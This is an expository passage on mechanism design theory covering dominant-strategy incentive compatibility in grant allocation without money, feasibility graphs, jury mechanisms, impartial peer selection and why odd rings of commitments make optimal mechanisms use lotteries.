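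Theorem 5 concerns all beliefs taken together, so the best menu for any one belief may still be short. For example, with two goods whose values are uniform, the best menu has three offers. Manelli and Vincent's *Bundling as an Optimal Selling Mechanism for a Multiple-Good Monopolist* gives conditions, mainly on the distribution, under which it is optimal for a seller to post one price for each possible bundle, without lotteries.

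The theorem rules out a common form that would narrow the seller's search before she looks at the distribution of types, but it doesn't show that any particular mechanism lacks a short description. Finite menus whose probabilities and prices are all rational also come arbitrarily close to every truthful mechanism, and each of these menus can be written out in full. Even an infinite menu may have a short formula, as in the Beta example.

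A designer might also lose very little by using a simpler mechanism. A mechanism can be the only optimum and still earn just slightly more than simpler ones, as the infinite Beta menu does. For any belief with a bounded density, mechanisms that are close to each other earn nearly the same, so some finite menu always comes close to the best revenue. *The Menu-Size Complexity of Revenue Approximation* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Nisan, 2016) finds that if the values are independent, then for any share of the best revenue below 100%, some finite menu size secures it whatever the distributions. But for some correlated distributions, no finite menu secures a fixed share, as *Menu-size Complexity and Revenue Continuity of Buy-many Mechanisms* (2020) notes.

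The range of beliefs matters too. Theorem 5 allows any bounded density, including ones under which the two values are strongly correlated or concentrated in unusual places. It does not show whether the optimal mechanisms would be as varied if the seller knew, for instance, that the values were independent. Börgers and colleagues give a one-good example in which partial knowledge rules out many prices. If the seller knows only that the value lies between 0 and 1, no price strictly in between is dominated. Suppose she also knows that the probability that the value is at most v is either v or v². A price p then earns p(1 − p) or p(1 − p²) on average, and these are highest at 1/2 and about 0.577. Under both distributions, a price below 1/2 earns less than a price of 1/2, and a price above 0.577 earns less than a price of 0.577, so she needs to consider only prices between the two.

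Lahr and Niemeyer conclude that the model has "virtually no testable implications" to the extent that an outside analyst cannot observe the distribution of types, and that it offers "little normative guidance" to the extent that a designer is unsure of that distribution. An analyst who sees only a seller's menu can almost never show that the seller is failing to maximise revenue, because some belief would justify that menu or one very much like it. With data on what buyers would pay, the analyst could test whether the menu maximises revenue. A seller with a definite belief can likewise still compute a good menu and perhaps prove that it is the best, but the theory gives her no advice about the menu's form that holds whatever she believes.

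The theorems also do not identify the optimal menu for each belief the designer might hold. In the first version of their paper, Lahr and Niemeyer thought it implausible that anyone could work out in full generality how the best mechanism varies with the designer's objective and belief. In the revised version, they leave open the reverse question of which beliefs make a given extreme mechanism optimal.

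## Why is the problem hard with several agents who each simply want the good?

Selling two goods to one buyer is hard because the buyer's preferences have two dimensions. Preferences are simpler in the grant problem that Niemeyer and Preusser study, where every agent wants the one good. Without money, DIC means only that an agent's report cannot change that agent's own chance of winning. This is trivial to arrange for any single agent but difficult to arrange for all agents at once with only one good to give.

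### What the designer can learn about an agent

In the designer's payoff, Σₜ μ(t) Σᵢ qᵢ(t)·E[uᵢ | t], we can group the profiles that differ only in tᵢ. Within a group, agent i's chance of winning qᵢ is constant, so the payoff becomes

U(q) = Σᵢ Σ μ(t₋ᵢ)·qᵢ(t₋ᵢ)·E[uᵢ | t₋ᵢ],

where the inner sum runs over all the reports the others can make. The last factor is agent i's peer value, which is the designer's expected payoff from giving the good to agent i, judged only from the other agents' reports. What agents know about their own merit has dropped out.

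Suppose agent 1 knows whether her project is worth 1 or −1 to the designer, and both are equally likely. Agent 2's opinion of the project is right 80% of the time. If the opinion is favourable, agent 1's peer value is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and otherwise it is −0.6. A designer who funds the project whenever agent 2 approves earns 0.3 on average. A designer who knew what agent 1 knows would earn 0.5 on average, but agent 1 would always report that her project is good.

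### Giving an agent the good or using what the agent knows

Suppose the designer gives an agent the good at some profile. The agent must then get the good whatever she reports, as long as the other reports stay the same. So the designer can't choose who gets the good at each profile separately.

Wherever this promise applies, agent 1's report is useless to the designer, because it could only help choose among the other agents, and none of them gets the good. If the designer wants agent 1's report to decide between agents 2 and 3 for some reports by the other agents, then agent 1 cannot win when the others make those reports. An applicant may well be both the strongest candidate and the best judge of the rest, and the designer must then choose between giving that applicant the good and using their report to select someone else.

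### The feasibility graph

Niemeyer and Preusser turn this trade-off into a graph, which one can build in three steps.

- Draw a point for every commitment, meaning every combination of an agent i and a list t₋ᵢ of the others' reports.
- Join two points with a line if they promise the good to different agents at the same profile.
- Give each point the weight μ(t₋ᵢ)·E[uᵢ | t₋ᵢ], the probability of those reports times the peer value.

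Two commitments to the same agent never conflict. Commitments to different agents i and j conflict exactly when they assume the same reports from all the other agents, in which case there is one profile of reports at which both commitments apply.

A deterministic DIC mechanism is a set of points with no line between any two, which graph theorists call a stable set. Its payoff is the sum of its points' weights, so the best deterministic mechanism is the stable set with the largest total weight. A stochastic mechanism makes each commitment with some probability, and the probabilities of the commitments that apply at any one profile must sum to at most 1. If the designer had a separate good for every agent, there would be no lines, and the best mechanism would make every commitment whose weight is positive.

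With three agents who have two types each, we can picture the type profiles as the eight corners of a cube. Changing one agent's report moves us along an edge, so each of the twelve edges is a commitment to one agent. Two commitments conflict if their edges meet at a corner. A deterministic mechanism is a matching, a set of edges that never meet.

The cube has 108 matchings. With four agents there are 41,025, and with five about 14 billion. Computers can find the best matching in a graph quickly without listing them all, so the number of matchings alone doesn't make the problem hard. But if an agent has three types, a commitment to that agent covers three profiles and is no longer an edge. The methods for matchings then fail, and the general problem of finding the best deterministic mechanism is NP-hard, which roughly means that nobody expects a fast method for it.

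### Jury mechanisms

The easiest way to avoid conflicts is to fix everyone's role before anyone reports. In a jury mechanism, jurors report but never win, and candidates may win but cannot influence the outcome. For a given jury, it is best to award the good to the candidate with the highest expected value given the jurors' reports, or to keep it if no candidate's expected value is positive. Scientific reviewing by people with no stake in the outcome works similarly.

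By Theorem 1 of Niemeyer and Preusser, a designer who can keep the good can safely restrict attention to juries only if there are just two agents. If the good must always go to an agent, this restriction is also safe with three.

The two-agent case has a short proof. Let a be the highest chance of winning that agent 1 gets under any report by agent 2, and let b be the highest chance that agent 2 gets under any report by agent 1. The two reports that produce these chances can occur together, so a + b ≤ 1. Now let V₁ be the average of agent 1's peer value, counting negative values as zero. The mechanism earns at most a·V₁ from agent 1, because it can do no better than to give her the chance a whenever her peer value is positive and nothing otherwise. With V₂ defined in the same way for agent 2, the total is at most

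a·V₁ + b·V₂,

which cannot exceed the larger of V₁ and V₂. But V₁ is what the designer earns by making agent 2 the juror and agent 1 the candidate, and V₂ is what the reverse earns. So one of these two juries is optimal, and no lottery beats it.

Holzman and Moulin (2013), in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, prove the deterministic version for three agents and a good that must go to one of them. Suppose agent 1 can change the winner at some reports of agents 2 and 3. She never wins at those reports, so one of her messages, A, makes agent 2 win and another, B, makes agent 3 win.

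Agent 3's own report can't affect whether he wins, so if he changes it, he still wins after message B and still loses after message A. Agent 1 doesn't win after A either, because she would then also win after B, where agent 3 wins. So agent 2 wins after A whatever agent 3 reports, and hence also whatever agent 2 reports. By the same argument, agent 3 always wins after B. Agent 1 is therefore a juror who picks one of the other two, and nobody else has any influence.

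*Simple Allocation with Correlated Types* (Niemeyer and Preusser, 2023), an earlier version of their paper, extends this to lotteries. If two agents both have a chance strictly between 0 and 1 of getting the good at some profile, the designer can move a little probability from one to the other. DIC then forces further shifts at other profiles. With three agents, these shifts can always be completed in either direction, so the mechanism is a mixture of two others and is not extreme. So some optimal mechanism has at most one juror, which means the designer ignores what at least two of the three agents know.

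We can check the deterministic result on the cube. Nine of the 108 matchings use every corner, so they always allocate the good. In three of these, the same agent always wins, and in the other six, one agent chooses between the other two. If the designer may keep the good, 99 more matchings are possible, and 56 of those are not jury mechanisms.

The option to keep the good has the same effect as adding an agent who never reports and whose winning is worth nothing. So two agents with this option resemble three without it, and three with it resemble four without it. The argument above fails with four agents.

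### Three commitments that beat every jury

Each of three agents has type 1 or type 2 with equal probability, independently of the others. The types are still informative because each agent's value to the designer depends on the other two agents' types. This value is 1 in the cases below and −1 in all others.

| Who is worth 1, and when | Profiles (t₁, t₂, t₃) covered |
| --- | --- |
| Agent 1, if (t₂, t₃) = (1, 2) | (1, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 2) |
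| Agent 2, if (t₁, t₃) = (2, 1) | (2, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 1) |
| Agent 3, if (t₁, t₂) = (1, 2) | (1, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 2) |

No profile appears twice, so the designer can make all three commitments. Each applies with probability 1/4 and yields 1 when it does, so the expected total is 3/4. The designer keeps the good at (1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2), where giving it to any agent would yield −1. A designer who could see the types would do no better.

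Juries do much worse. With agents 2 and 3 as jurors, the designer can keep only the promise to agent 1, which earns 1/4. With agent 1 as the only juror, if agent 1 reports type 2, agent 2 is worth 1 or −1 with equal probability, so 0 on average, while agent 3 is always worth −1. If agent 1 reports type 1, these values are swapped. The example is the same from each agent's position, so any single juror earns 0 and any pair earns 1/4. With no jurors, each agent is worth −1/2 on average, so the designer keeps the good.

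In the best mechanism, agent 1 wins if agents 2 and 3 report (1, 2). If they report (2, 1), agent 1 decides between them. Agent 3 wins if agent 1's type is 1, and agent 2 wins if it is 2. Agent 1's role therefore changes with the others' reports, which cannot happen in a jury.

So far the designer's wishes have not conflicted, but they do if agent 1 is worth 0.6, instead of −1, when (t₂, t₃) = (1, 1). The designer would then like to give her the good at (1, 1, 1), where it currently goes unused. But this would require also giving it to her at (2, 1, 1), where it is promised to agent 2. To free that profile, the designer would have to drop the whole promise to agent 2, including its part at (2, 2, 1), and would lose a weight of 1/4 to gain one of 0.15. The designer therefore does better to leave the good unused at (1, 1, 1).

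Next, let agent 3 also be worth 0.6 when (t₁, t₂) = (2, 2). This commitment covers (2, 2, 1) and (2, 2, 2), and it too conflicts only with the promise to agent 2. Neither new commitment is worth that promise by itself, but dropping the promise makes room for both. The payoff is then

(1 + 1 + 0.6 + 0.6)/4 = 0.8,

which is more than 3/4. In the new optimum, agent 1 wins if agent 2 reports type 1 and agent 3 wins if agent 2 reports type 2. Agent 2 used to win a quarter of the time and has become the only juror.

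Whether agent 1 should get the good at (1, 1, 1) thus depends on what agent 3 is worth at (2, 2, 2), even though every agent's report differs between the two profiles. In Myerson's auction, the seller can pick the winner at each profile by comparing virtual values at that profile alone. Here the designer has to follow the conflicts from one commitment to the next, and these chains can get longer and branch when there are more agents and types.

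### Impartial selection

Holzman and Moulin ask how a group of peers should award a prize to one of its members when each member nominates one other. They call a rule impartial if an agent's message never affects whether that agent wins, which is the same as DIC when agents care only about winning. They look for rules with reasonable properties, without assuming a distribution of types or a designer with a payoff.

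Choosing the person with the most nominations is not impartial. Suppose agent 1 nominates 2, 2 nominates 3 and 3 nominates 1, and 1 wins the tie-break. If 1 nominates 3 instead, 3 wins with two nominations. Agent 1 therefore has a reason not to nominate 3, even if 3 is the most deserving.

No impartial rule can meet two modest requirements together, that nobody wins without a nomination and that a person whom everyone else nominates always wins. For four agents, Holzman and Moulin's proof takes only a few steps. Suppose some impartial rule satisfies both. Average it over all ways of renaming the agents, which gives a lottery that treats them symmetrically and still has both properties. Now let 1 nominate 2, 2 nominate 3, and both 3 and 4 nominate 1.

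- If 3 switched to 4, the nominations would form a ring and each agent would win with probability 1/4. Agent 3's vote can't affect 3's own chance, so it is already 1/4.
- If 1 switched to 3, then 1 and 3 would have two nominations each, in symmetric positions, and would win with probability 1/2 each. So 1's chance is already 1/2.
- Agent 4 has no nominations and cannot win, which leaves 1/4 for agent 2.
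- If 2 now switches to 1, everyone else nominates 1. Agent 2 keeps a chance of 1/4, so agent 1 wins with probability 3/4, when it should be 1.

Holzman and Moulin's proposal divides the agents into districts. An agent nominated by a majority of their district becomes a finalist, and the agents who are not finalists choose the winner from among the finalists. A finalist's vote cannot affect that finalist's chance of winning, because it doesn't count in the final and nobody else in the district can have a majority. If there are no finalists, the prize goes to a default winner fixed in advance, who may have no nominations. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, a 2026 paper on peer review, mentions rules that divide the agents this way as a defence against reviewers who rank their competitors low.

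The commitments in the three-agent example also appear in this literature. Holzman and Moulin describe a rule, adapted from work by Kato and Ohseto, for three agents around a circle and a fourth outside it, each with two possible messages. If we fix the fourth agent's message at 0 and count that agent's wins as the designer keeping the good, we get exactly the three-commitment mechanism. Holzman and Moulin used the rule to show that four agents can all have both some influence and some chance of winning.

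According to the survey by Olckers and Walsh (2024), most theoretical work on peer selection concerns impartial mechanisms. Much of it judges a rule by its worst case. Fischer and Klimm's *Optimal Impartial Selection* gives a randomised rule whose winner has, in expectation, at least half as many nominations as the most popular agent. No impartial rule can guarantee more. Randomly splitting the agents into voters and candidates, the natural counterpart of a jury, guarantees only a quarter. When each agent nominates one other, a rule in *Impartial Selection with Predictions* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2025) matches the highest number of nominations if it has a correct forecast of who will get it, and still guarantees half if the forecast is wrong.

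These guarantees hold without assuming a distribution, which is useful to a designer who has no idea what the agents know. They don't identify the best mechanism for a designer who does have a belief about this. Niemeyer and Preusser prove that if the good must always go to someone, a DIC mechanism that treats the agents' reports interchangeably, as a ballot count does, has to ignore all of them. In that case, a designer who wants to use the reports can't simplify the problem by disregarding who made each one.

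### Agents with friends and enemies

So far the agents have not cared who wins if they lose. *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies* (Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński, 2025) drops this assumption. In its model, a planner wants to give a grant to somebody who needs it, and all the agents know who is needy. Each agent wants above all to win, but if it can't, it prefers a friend to win and an enemy to lose, whether or not they are needy. A truthful mechanism must therefore also prevent agents from helping their friends or harming their enemies by lying.

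A planner who knows who is neutral towards whom can rely on neutral reports. An agent whom any neutral peer calls not needy gets nothing. For any other agent i, let k be the number of agents, including i, who have not been called not needy by anyone neutral towards both them and i. Agent i then gets the grant with probability 1/k. Under this rule, a report affects only agents towards whom its author is neutral. If every two agents have a neutral peer in common and everyone is honest, k is the number of needy agents, so the grant always goes to someone who needs it. Three or more agents who are all neutral towards one another therefore pose no problem. They all know the same thing, so the planner can do without any one agent's report. In Niemeyer and Preusser's model, by contrast, an agent may be the only one who knows something.

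The planner needs to know the relationships between agents. Bloch and colleagues show that with four or more agents and unknown relationships, no DIC mechanism always selects a needy agent when there is one. One can compare two situations with four agents. In situation X, only agent 1 is needy, and agents 1 and 2 are enemies. In situation Y, only agent 4 is needy, and agents 3 and 4 are enemies. In both, all other pairs are neutral.

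If everyone reports X, agent 1 must win. If agent 1 switches to reporting Y, her own chance of winning cannot change, so she still wins. If agent 2 then switches to Y as well, he would be lying in situation X, and his lie must not hurt his enemy, agent 1, so she still wins. Similarly, if everyone reports Y, agent 4 must win, and by the same reasoning he still wins after he and then agent 3 switch to X. Both sequences end with agents 1 and 2 reporting Y and agents 3 and 4 reporting X, so agents 1 and 4 would both have to win the only grant, which is impossible.

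The planner can still do better than choosing at random. One DIC mechanism draws two agents at random and lets the others vote between them. If each agent is independently needy with probability 1/2, a random choice selects a needy agent half the time, while this vote can select one up to 75% of the time. The vote does worse when many voters favour a friend over a needier rival.

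## Why must the best mechanism sometimes allocate by lottery?

In the grant problem, as elsewhere, tossing a coin between two rules before anyone reports never does better than using the better rule. But drawing the winner at random after the reports, with odds that depend on them, can do better than any deterministic mechanism. Niemeyer and Preusser write that such lotteries "cannot be purified without upsetting incentives", where purifying a lottery means replacing the draw with a definite winner. The gain comes from conflicts between the designer's commitments to different agents, not from randomness itself.

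### Seven commitments in a ring

Suppose agent 1 has three possible types, agents 2 and 3 have two each, and all 12 type profiles are equally likely. Each agent's value to the designer depends only on the other two agents' types. It is positive in the seven cases below and −1 in all others.

| Commitment | Who gets the good, and when | Peer value | Profiles (t₁, t₂, t₃) covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
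| A | Agent 1, if (t₂, t₃) = (1, 1) | 2/3 | (1, 1, 1), (2, 1, 1), (3, 1, 1) |
| B | Agent 2, if (t₁, t₃) = (2, 1) | 1 | (2, 1, 1), (2, 2, 1) |
| C | Agent 1, if (t₂, t₃) = (2, 1) | 2/3 | (1, 2, 1), (2, 2, 1), (3, 2, 1) |
| D | Agent 3, if (t₁, t₂) = (3, 2) | 1 | (3, 2, 1), (3, 2, 2) |
| E | Agent 1, if (t₂, t₃) = (2, 2) | 2/3 | (1, 2, 2), (2, 2, 2), (3, 2, 2) |
| F | Agent 2, if (t₁, t₃) = (1, 2) | 1 | (1, 1, 2), (1, 2, 2) |
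| G | Agent 3, if (t₁, t₂) = (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 2) |

Each commitment shares one profile with the next in the table, and G shares one with A. There are no other overlaps, so the seven commitments form a ring in the feasibility graph. They are also equally valuable, each with a weight of 1/6. A commitment to agent 1 applies with probability 1/4 and is worth 2/3, while a commitment to agent 2 or 3 applies with probability 1/6 and is worth 1.

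A deterministic mechanism cannot keep two neighbouring commitments. Keeping four would require a ring of at least eight, so it can keep at most three, and the best deterministic payoff is 3/6 = 1/2. Keeping A, C and E, for example, achieves this payoff by making agents 2 and 3 jurors and agent 1 the only candidate.

Now let the designer make each of the seven commitments with probability 1/2. At the seven profiles that two commitments share, two agents each win with probability 1/2. At three other profiles, agent 1 wins with probability 1/2 and the designer otherwise keeps the good. At the remaining two, the designer always keeps it. No agent's report affects their own chance, so the mechanism is DIC, and it earns

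7 × 1/2 × 1/6 = 7/12.

No DIC mechanism earns more than the lottery. The probabilities of two neighbouring commitments can add up to at most 1. There are seven such pairs, and every commitment belongs to two of them, so the seven probabilities add up to at most 7/2. They reach 7/2 only if every pair adds up to exactly 1. Then A and C have the same probability, as do C and E, and E and G. So G and A have equal probabilities, and because they are neighbours, those probabilities add up to 1. Both are therefore 1/2, and so are all the others. This makes the lottery the only optimum, and therefore an extreme point.

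The result does not depend on the equal weights. If agent 1's peer value in commitment A were any positive number up to 1, instead of 2/3, the same lottery would be the only optimum.

### Winning half the time and still having a say

Under a deterministic mechanism, given the other agents' reports, agent 1 either wins or can influence who else wins, but not both. The lottery gives her a chance of winning and lets her influence the allocation when she loses. If agents 2 and 3 both report 1, she wins with probability 1/2 whatever she reports. Otherwise, her report determines the outcome: agent 3 wins if she reports 1, agent 2 wins if she reports 2, and the designer keeps the good if she reports 3. Niemeyer and Preusser attribute the benefit of lotteries to this flexibility.

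To see why the designer can't just name a winner at each profile, suppose agent 1 wins for certain at (1, 1, 1).

- She must then also win at (2, 1, 1), so agent 2 loses there and, by DIC, at (2, 2, 1).
- Unless the designer wastes the good at (2, 2, 1), agent 1 wins there and hence at (3, 2, 1). Agent 3 therefore loses at (3, 2, 1) and at (3, 2, 2).
- Agent 1 then wins at (3, 2, 2) and hence at (1, 2, 2), so agent 2 loses at (1, 2, 2) and at (1, 1, 2).
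- That leaves agent 3 to win at (1, 1, 2), and therefore at (1, 1, 1), where agent 1 has already won.

The designer can avoid this problem only by violating DIC or by leaving the good unallocated at some profile where giving it to either of two agents would be worthwhile. Letting agent 3 win at (1, 1, 1) leads to the same problem in the other direction. In a ring of six, the designer could keep every second commitment without running into it.

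### Why a coin tossed in advance is not enough

There are seven ways to keep three of the seven commitments. If the designer picks one of these ways at random before anyone reports, each commitment is kept with probability 3/7 and the payoff is still 1/2.

No other mixture of deterministic DIC mechanisms reproduces the lottery either. In such a mixture, each commitment would be in force with probability 1/2, and neighbouring commitments could never be in force together. So for any coin result, exactly one of every two neighbours would be in force. Commitments in force would then have to alternate with those not in force all the way around a ring of seven, which is impossible because seven is odd.

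*Optimal Auctions with Correlated Bidders are Easy* (Dobzinski, Fu and Kleinberg, 2010) distinguishes two kinds of truthfulness. A mechanism is universally truthful if it chooses at random among deterministic truthful mechanisms, so that an agent has no reason to lie even after learning the result of the draw. It is truthful in expectation if reporting truthfully maximizes each agent's expected utility over the draw. The seven-commitment lottery is truthful only in expectation. If the designer held the draw early and the result leaked, then for at least one result some agent could gain by lying. The designer must therefore hold the draw after the agents report, or keep the result secret until then. The agents' attitudes to risk do not matter, because each agent cares only about winning and cannot change its probability of winning by lying.

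### Which problems contain odd rings

In graph theory, a hole is a ring of four or more points in which no line joins two non-neighboring points, and an odd hole is a hole with an odd number of points. By Theorem 2 of Niemeyer and Preusser, the set of DIC mechanisms has stochastic extreme points exactly when there are three or more agents and at least one has three or more types.

To find where odd holes occur, we can treat a hole as a walk through type profiles that ends where it began. Each commitment in the hole gives one step of the walk, from the profile it shares with one neighbour to the profile it shares with the other. Only the report of the agent who would get the good changes in that step. That agent's report must change, because otherwise the two neighbours would apply at the same profile and conflict with each other.

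With two agents, the steps alternate between them, so the number of steps is even. If every agent has only two types, each step switches one agent's report to the other type. Each report must switch an even number of times to return to its starting value, so the number of steps is again even.

With three types, an agent's report can return to its starting value in three steps, for example from 2 to 3 to 1 and back to 2. Two other agents' reports can return in two steps each, which makes seven steps in total, as in the example. No odd hole is shorter, because every agent who takes part needs at least two steps. A hole of five would therefore involve only two agents, and their steps would have to alternate, which is impossible in a cycle with an odd number of steps.

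If the good must always go to someone, the example still works with a fourth agent who never reports and whose winning is worth nothing.

### Perfect graphs

The walk shows when odd holes exist. Niemeyer and Preusser use the theory of perfect graphs to prove the separate claim that a designer doesn't need lotteries when there are no odd holes.

A colouring of a graph gives different colours to any two points joined by a line. A clique is a set of points that are all joined to one another, so it needs as many colours as it has points. A graph is perfect if it needs only as many colours as its largest clique has points, and the same is true of every graph we get by deleting some of its points. An odd hole is not perfect, because its largest cliques have two points but it needs three colours, since two colours cannot alternate around an odd ring.

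Suppose a mechanism makes every commitment with a probability that is a multiple of 1/N. The designer wants to spread it over N days, running one deterministic mechanism each day, so that a commitment with probability m/N is in force on m days. In a graph of this problem, each such commitment has m copies, and lines join these copies to one another and to all copies of any conflicting commitment. Each colour represents a day, so a timetable is a colouring with N colours.

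If several commitments all conflict with one another, they all apply at some single profile. Their probabilities at that profile add up to at most 1, so no clique has more than N copies. By a lemma of László Lovász, if the original graph is perfect, so is the graph with copies. N colours are then enough, so the lottery is an equal mixture of N deterministic mechanisms. The ring of seven, with N = 2, would need a third colour.

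The converse is also true. *Progress on Perfect Graphs* (Chudnovsky, Robertson and colleagues, 2003) proves a 1975 theorem by Václav Chvátal, which implies that every stochastic mechanism is a mixture of deterministic ones if and only if the feasibility graph is perfect.

So the designer needs to know which graphs are perfect. In 1961 Claude Berge conjectured that a graph is perfect unless it contains an odd hole or an odd antihole, which is an odd hole with every line removed and every unjoined pair of points joined. *The Strong Perfect Graph Theorem* (Chudnovsky, Robertson and colleagues, 2002) proves this by showing that every graph with neither obstacle belongs to one of a few basic classes or splits in a way that the smallest counterexample could not.

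A feasibility graph is perfect unless it contains an odd hole, because antiholes add no further cases. An antihole with seven or more points contains two triangles that share two points and whose third points have no line between them. In a feasibility graph, the two shared commitments conflict at only one profile. Both third commitments must apply at that profile, so they also conflict and have a line between them. A feasibility graph therefore cannot contain an antihole of this size. An antihole with five points is a ring of five, which the walk has already excluded.

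Theorem 4 applies this to individual mechanisms. If the commitments that an extreme mechanism makes with probability strictly between 0 and 1 are divided into connected groups, every group contains an odd hole. A group without one would be perfect, so the designer could replace its lottery with a mixture of deterministic choices without changing the rest of the mechanism, and the mechanism would not be extreme. However, a mechanism with an odd hole is not always extreme. The mechanism that gives each of the seven commitments probability 3/7 has an odd hole but is a mixture of other mechanisms.

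### How many extreme mechanisms use lotteries

Niemeyer and Preusser show in Theorem 3 that with three or more agents, the share of extreme points that are deterministic mechanisms approaches zero as the agents' type spaces grow.

Among mechanisms that use only the commitments in a single ring of seven, there are 29 deterministic ones, including the one that never allocates the good, and just one stochastic extreme point. But larger type spaces contain many rings. Suppose agent 1 has 300 types and agents 2 and 3 have 200 each, and we build 100 copies of the ring, each from its own types. Commitments in different copies never conflict, so the designer can choose any of the 30 possibilities for each copy separately. The resulting mechanism is deterministic only if all 100 choices are, which is true of (29/30)¹⁰⁰, or about 3%, of the mechanisms built this way. The theorem also covers all the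 commitments outside these rings.

Theorem 3 concerns the share of extreme points that are stochastic, not how often a designer's best mechanism is stochastic. But Niemeyer and Preusser show that every extreme point is the only optimum for some joint distribution of types and values, so a designer who has not yet looked at the distribution must keep all of them as candidates, including the stochastic ones.

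### What a lottery can be worth

In the example, the lottery earns 7/12, a sixth more than the 1/2 that the best deterministic mechanism earns. A designer who could see the types would earn 3/4, so the lottery recovers a third of that mechanism's shortfall.

The gain from a single odd hole shrinks as the hole gets longer. In a hole of k commitments, a deterministic mechanism keeps at most (k − 1)/2 of them. *Integer round-up property for the chromatic number of some h-perfect graphs* (2014) lists this inequality among the standard constraints on mixtures of stable sets. The half-each lottery has a total of k/2. With equal weights, the ratio of the lottery's total to the deterministic maximum is k/(k − 1), which is 7/6 for the shortest odd hole and 9/8 for the next.

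Holes can overlap, so this does not limit the gain in general, but a short argument limits it for three agents. If the designer takes the best stochastic mechanism and stops giving the good to the agent who contributes least to its payoff, the other two still contribute at least two thirds of that payoff. The excluded agent is now a juror, and after each report she makes, the designer has a two-agent problem, in which a deterministic jury does as well as any lottery. So some deterministic mechanism achieves at least two thirds of the best stochastic payoff. The same bound follows from a theorem by Gerke and McDiarmid on how far a graph is from perfect, which *Network Coding in a Multicast Switch* (2008) restates. With n agents, keeping the two who contribute most guarantees only 2/n of the best stochastic payoff.

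### Lotteries in other problems

A similar pattern holds when values are correlated and the designer can charge payments. Dobzinski and colleagues show that, in selling one good under DIC, lotteries don't help if there are two bidders or if every bidder has only two possible values. With three bidders and three possible values each, they find a truthful mechanism that is not a mixture of deterministic ones.

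They also bound how much revenue a seller can lose by avoiding lotteries. She can exclude all but the two highest bidders, use the other bids to update her beliefs about those two, and run the best auction for them. With only two bidders, that auction can be deterministic, and it earns at least 3/5 of the revenue of the best auction that allows lotteries. In the worst example they found, lotteries raise revenue by only 0.1%, far less than the bound allows.

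With one agent and payments, a designer can often remove lotteries by using a single random number. *Screening Frontiers* (2026) considers mechanisms in which higher types get better lotteries, meaning lotteries at least as likely to exceed any given level of quality. Suppose quality is a single number. The designer draws a number between 0 and 1, say 0.3, and gives each type the quality at the 30th percentile of that type's lottery. Higher types then always get at least as much quality as lower types, so with suitable payments the rule is truthful for every number drawn. The lottery's payoff is the average of the payoffs from these deterministic rules, so at least one of them does at least as well as the lottery. In the ring of seven, a shared random number would have to work for several agents at once, and no division of its values keeps every pair of neighbours apart.

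Replacing a lottery can also mean keeping the agents' average payoffs unchanged, which is stricter than matching the designer's payoff. A 2019 result by Chen and colleagues replaces stochastic mechanisms with deterministic ones in this stricter sense. Yang and Yang prove that, in their setting, no deterministic DIC mechanism gives agents the same average payoffs as a mechanism that uses lotteries, so the replacements cannot be DIC. A seller may still find a deterministic DIC mechanism that earns as much, but some types will have different average payoffs under it.

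Lotteries can also help a designer learn how strongly agents want something, as they do in the sale of two goods to one buyer. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information*, examine a problem without payments that Antonio Miralles studied in 2012. A planner allocates two objects to maximize the agents' total benefit. If all the agents prefer the same object, the planner uses lotteries under the best BIC rule to find out who wants it most. Arieli and colleagues prove that if the planner did not need to give the agents a reason to be honest, some other allocation would make at least one agent better off on average than under this rule, and none worse off. In Niemeyer and Preusser's problem, the designer cannot use lotteries to learn how much an agent wants the good, since every type accepts any chance of winning it.

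## How does the best mechanism change with the distribution of types and values?

When a designer's beliefs about the distribution change, her objective changes but the set of DIC mechanisms she chooses from does not, because truthfulness does not depend on her beliefs. With finitely many types, her payoff is a weighted sum of the numbers that make up the mechanism, and the distribution determines the weights. If we treat the weights as a vector, the best mechanism is the point of the set that lies furthest in the vector's direction.

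### A cone for each extreme point

In the triangle from the two-agent example, a and b are the two agents' chances of getting the good. If the agents are worth w₁ and w₂ to her, her payoff is w₁a + w₂b. The corner (1, 0) is optimal if w₁ is at least w₂ and at least zero. The corner (0, 1) is optimal if w₂ is at least w₁ and at least zero, and (0, 0) is optimal if neither is positive. Each condition holds on a wedge of directions (w₁, w₂), and the three wedges fill the plane.

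With more dimensions, the wedges become cones. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change which mechanism is best. A mechanism that is best for two distributions is also best for every mixture of them, since no other mechanism earns more under either.

The best mechanism stays the same as the distribution varies within a cone. On a border between cones, several extreme points are optimal, and crossing the border makes the best mechanism jump from one to another. If w₂ is 0.5 and w₁ rises from 0.49 to 0.51, agent 2 goes from always getting the good to never getting it. The designer's payoff rises continuously, from 0.50 to 0.51.

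Niemeyer and Preusser's grant problem has finitely many extreme points, and each is the only optimum for some distribution. The cone of weights for which an extreme point is optimal therefore has an interior. A designer whose weights lie in that interior can be slightly wrong about them and still choose the best mechanism.

When a seller has one good and one buyer who can pay money, the best mechanism is a posted price, and changing the distribution of the buyer's value changes only that price. Suppose the buyer values the good at 3 with probability h and at 1 otherwise. A price of 1 earns 1 and a price of 3 earns 3h on average, so the best price jumps from 1 to 3 when h passes 1/3. If the value is instead uniform on [0, b], the best price is b/2, which moves smoothly with b.

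### A lottery between two deterministic rules

The ring of seven commitments shows how the form itself can change. Commitments A, C and E promise the good to agent 1, B and F promise it to agent 2, and D and G promise it to agent 3. Each conflicts only with its two neighbours in the ring. Let agent 1's peer value now be 4/15 in each of A, C and E, and let the other agents' peer values be 0.4 in D, F and G, so that these six commitments each have weight 1/15. We can vary the peer value v in B, where agents 1 and 3 report types 2 and 1 respectively. B applies with probability 1/6, so its weight is v/6.

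| Agent 2's peer value in B | Best mechanism | Payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| v below 0 | Three of the other six commitments, such as A, C and E | 1/5 |
| v between 0 and 0.8 | Each of the seven with probability 1/2 | 1/5 + v/12 |
| v above 0.8 | B and two others, such as D and F | 2/15 + v/6 |

If v is negative, the designer drops B. The other six commitments form a chain instead of a ring, and she can keep at most three of them.

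Once v is positive, she would like to keep B as well. With the lottery, she can do this half the time without giving up anything, because keeping each of the other six half the time is worth as much as keeping three of them for certain. Keeping B for certain would add another v/12, but she could then keep only two of the others, a loss of 1/15, so it is worthwhile only if v exceeds 0.8.

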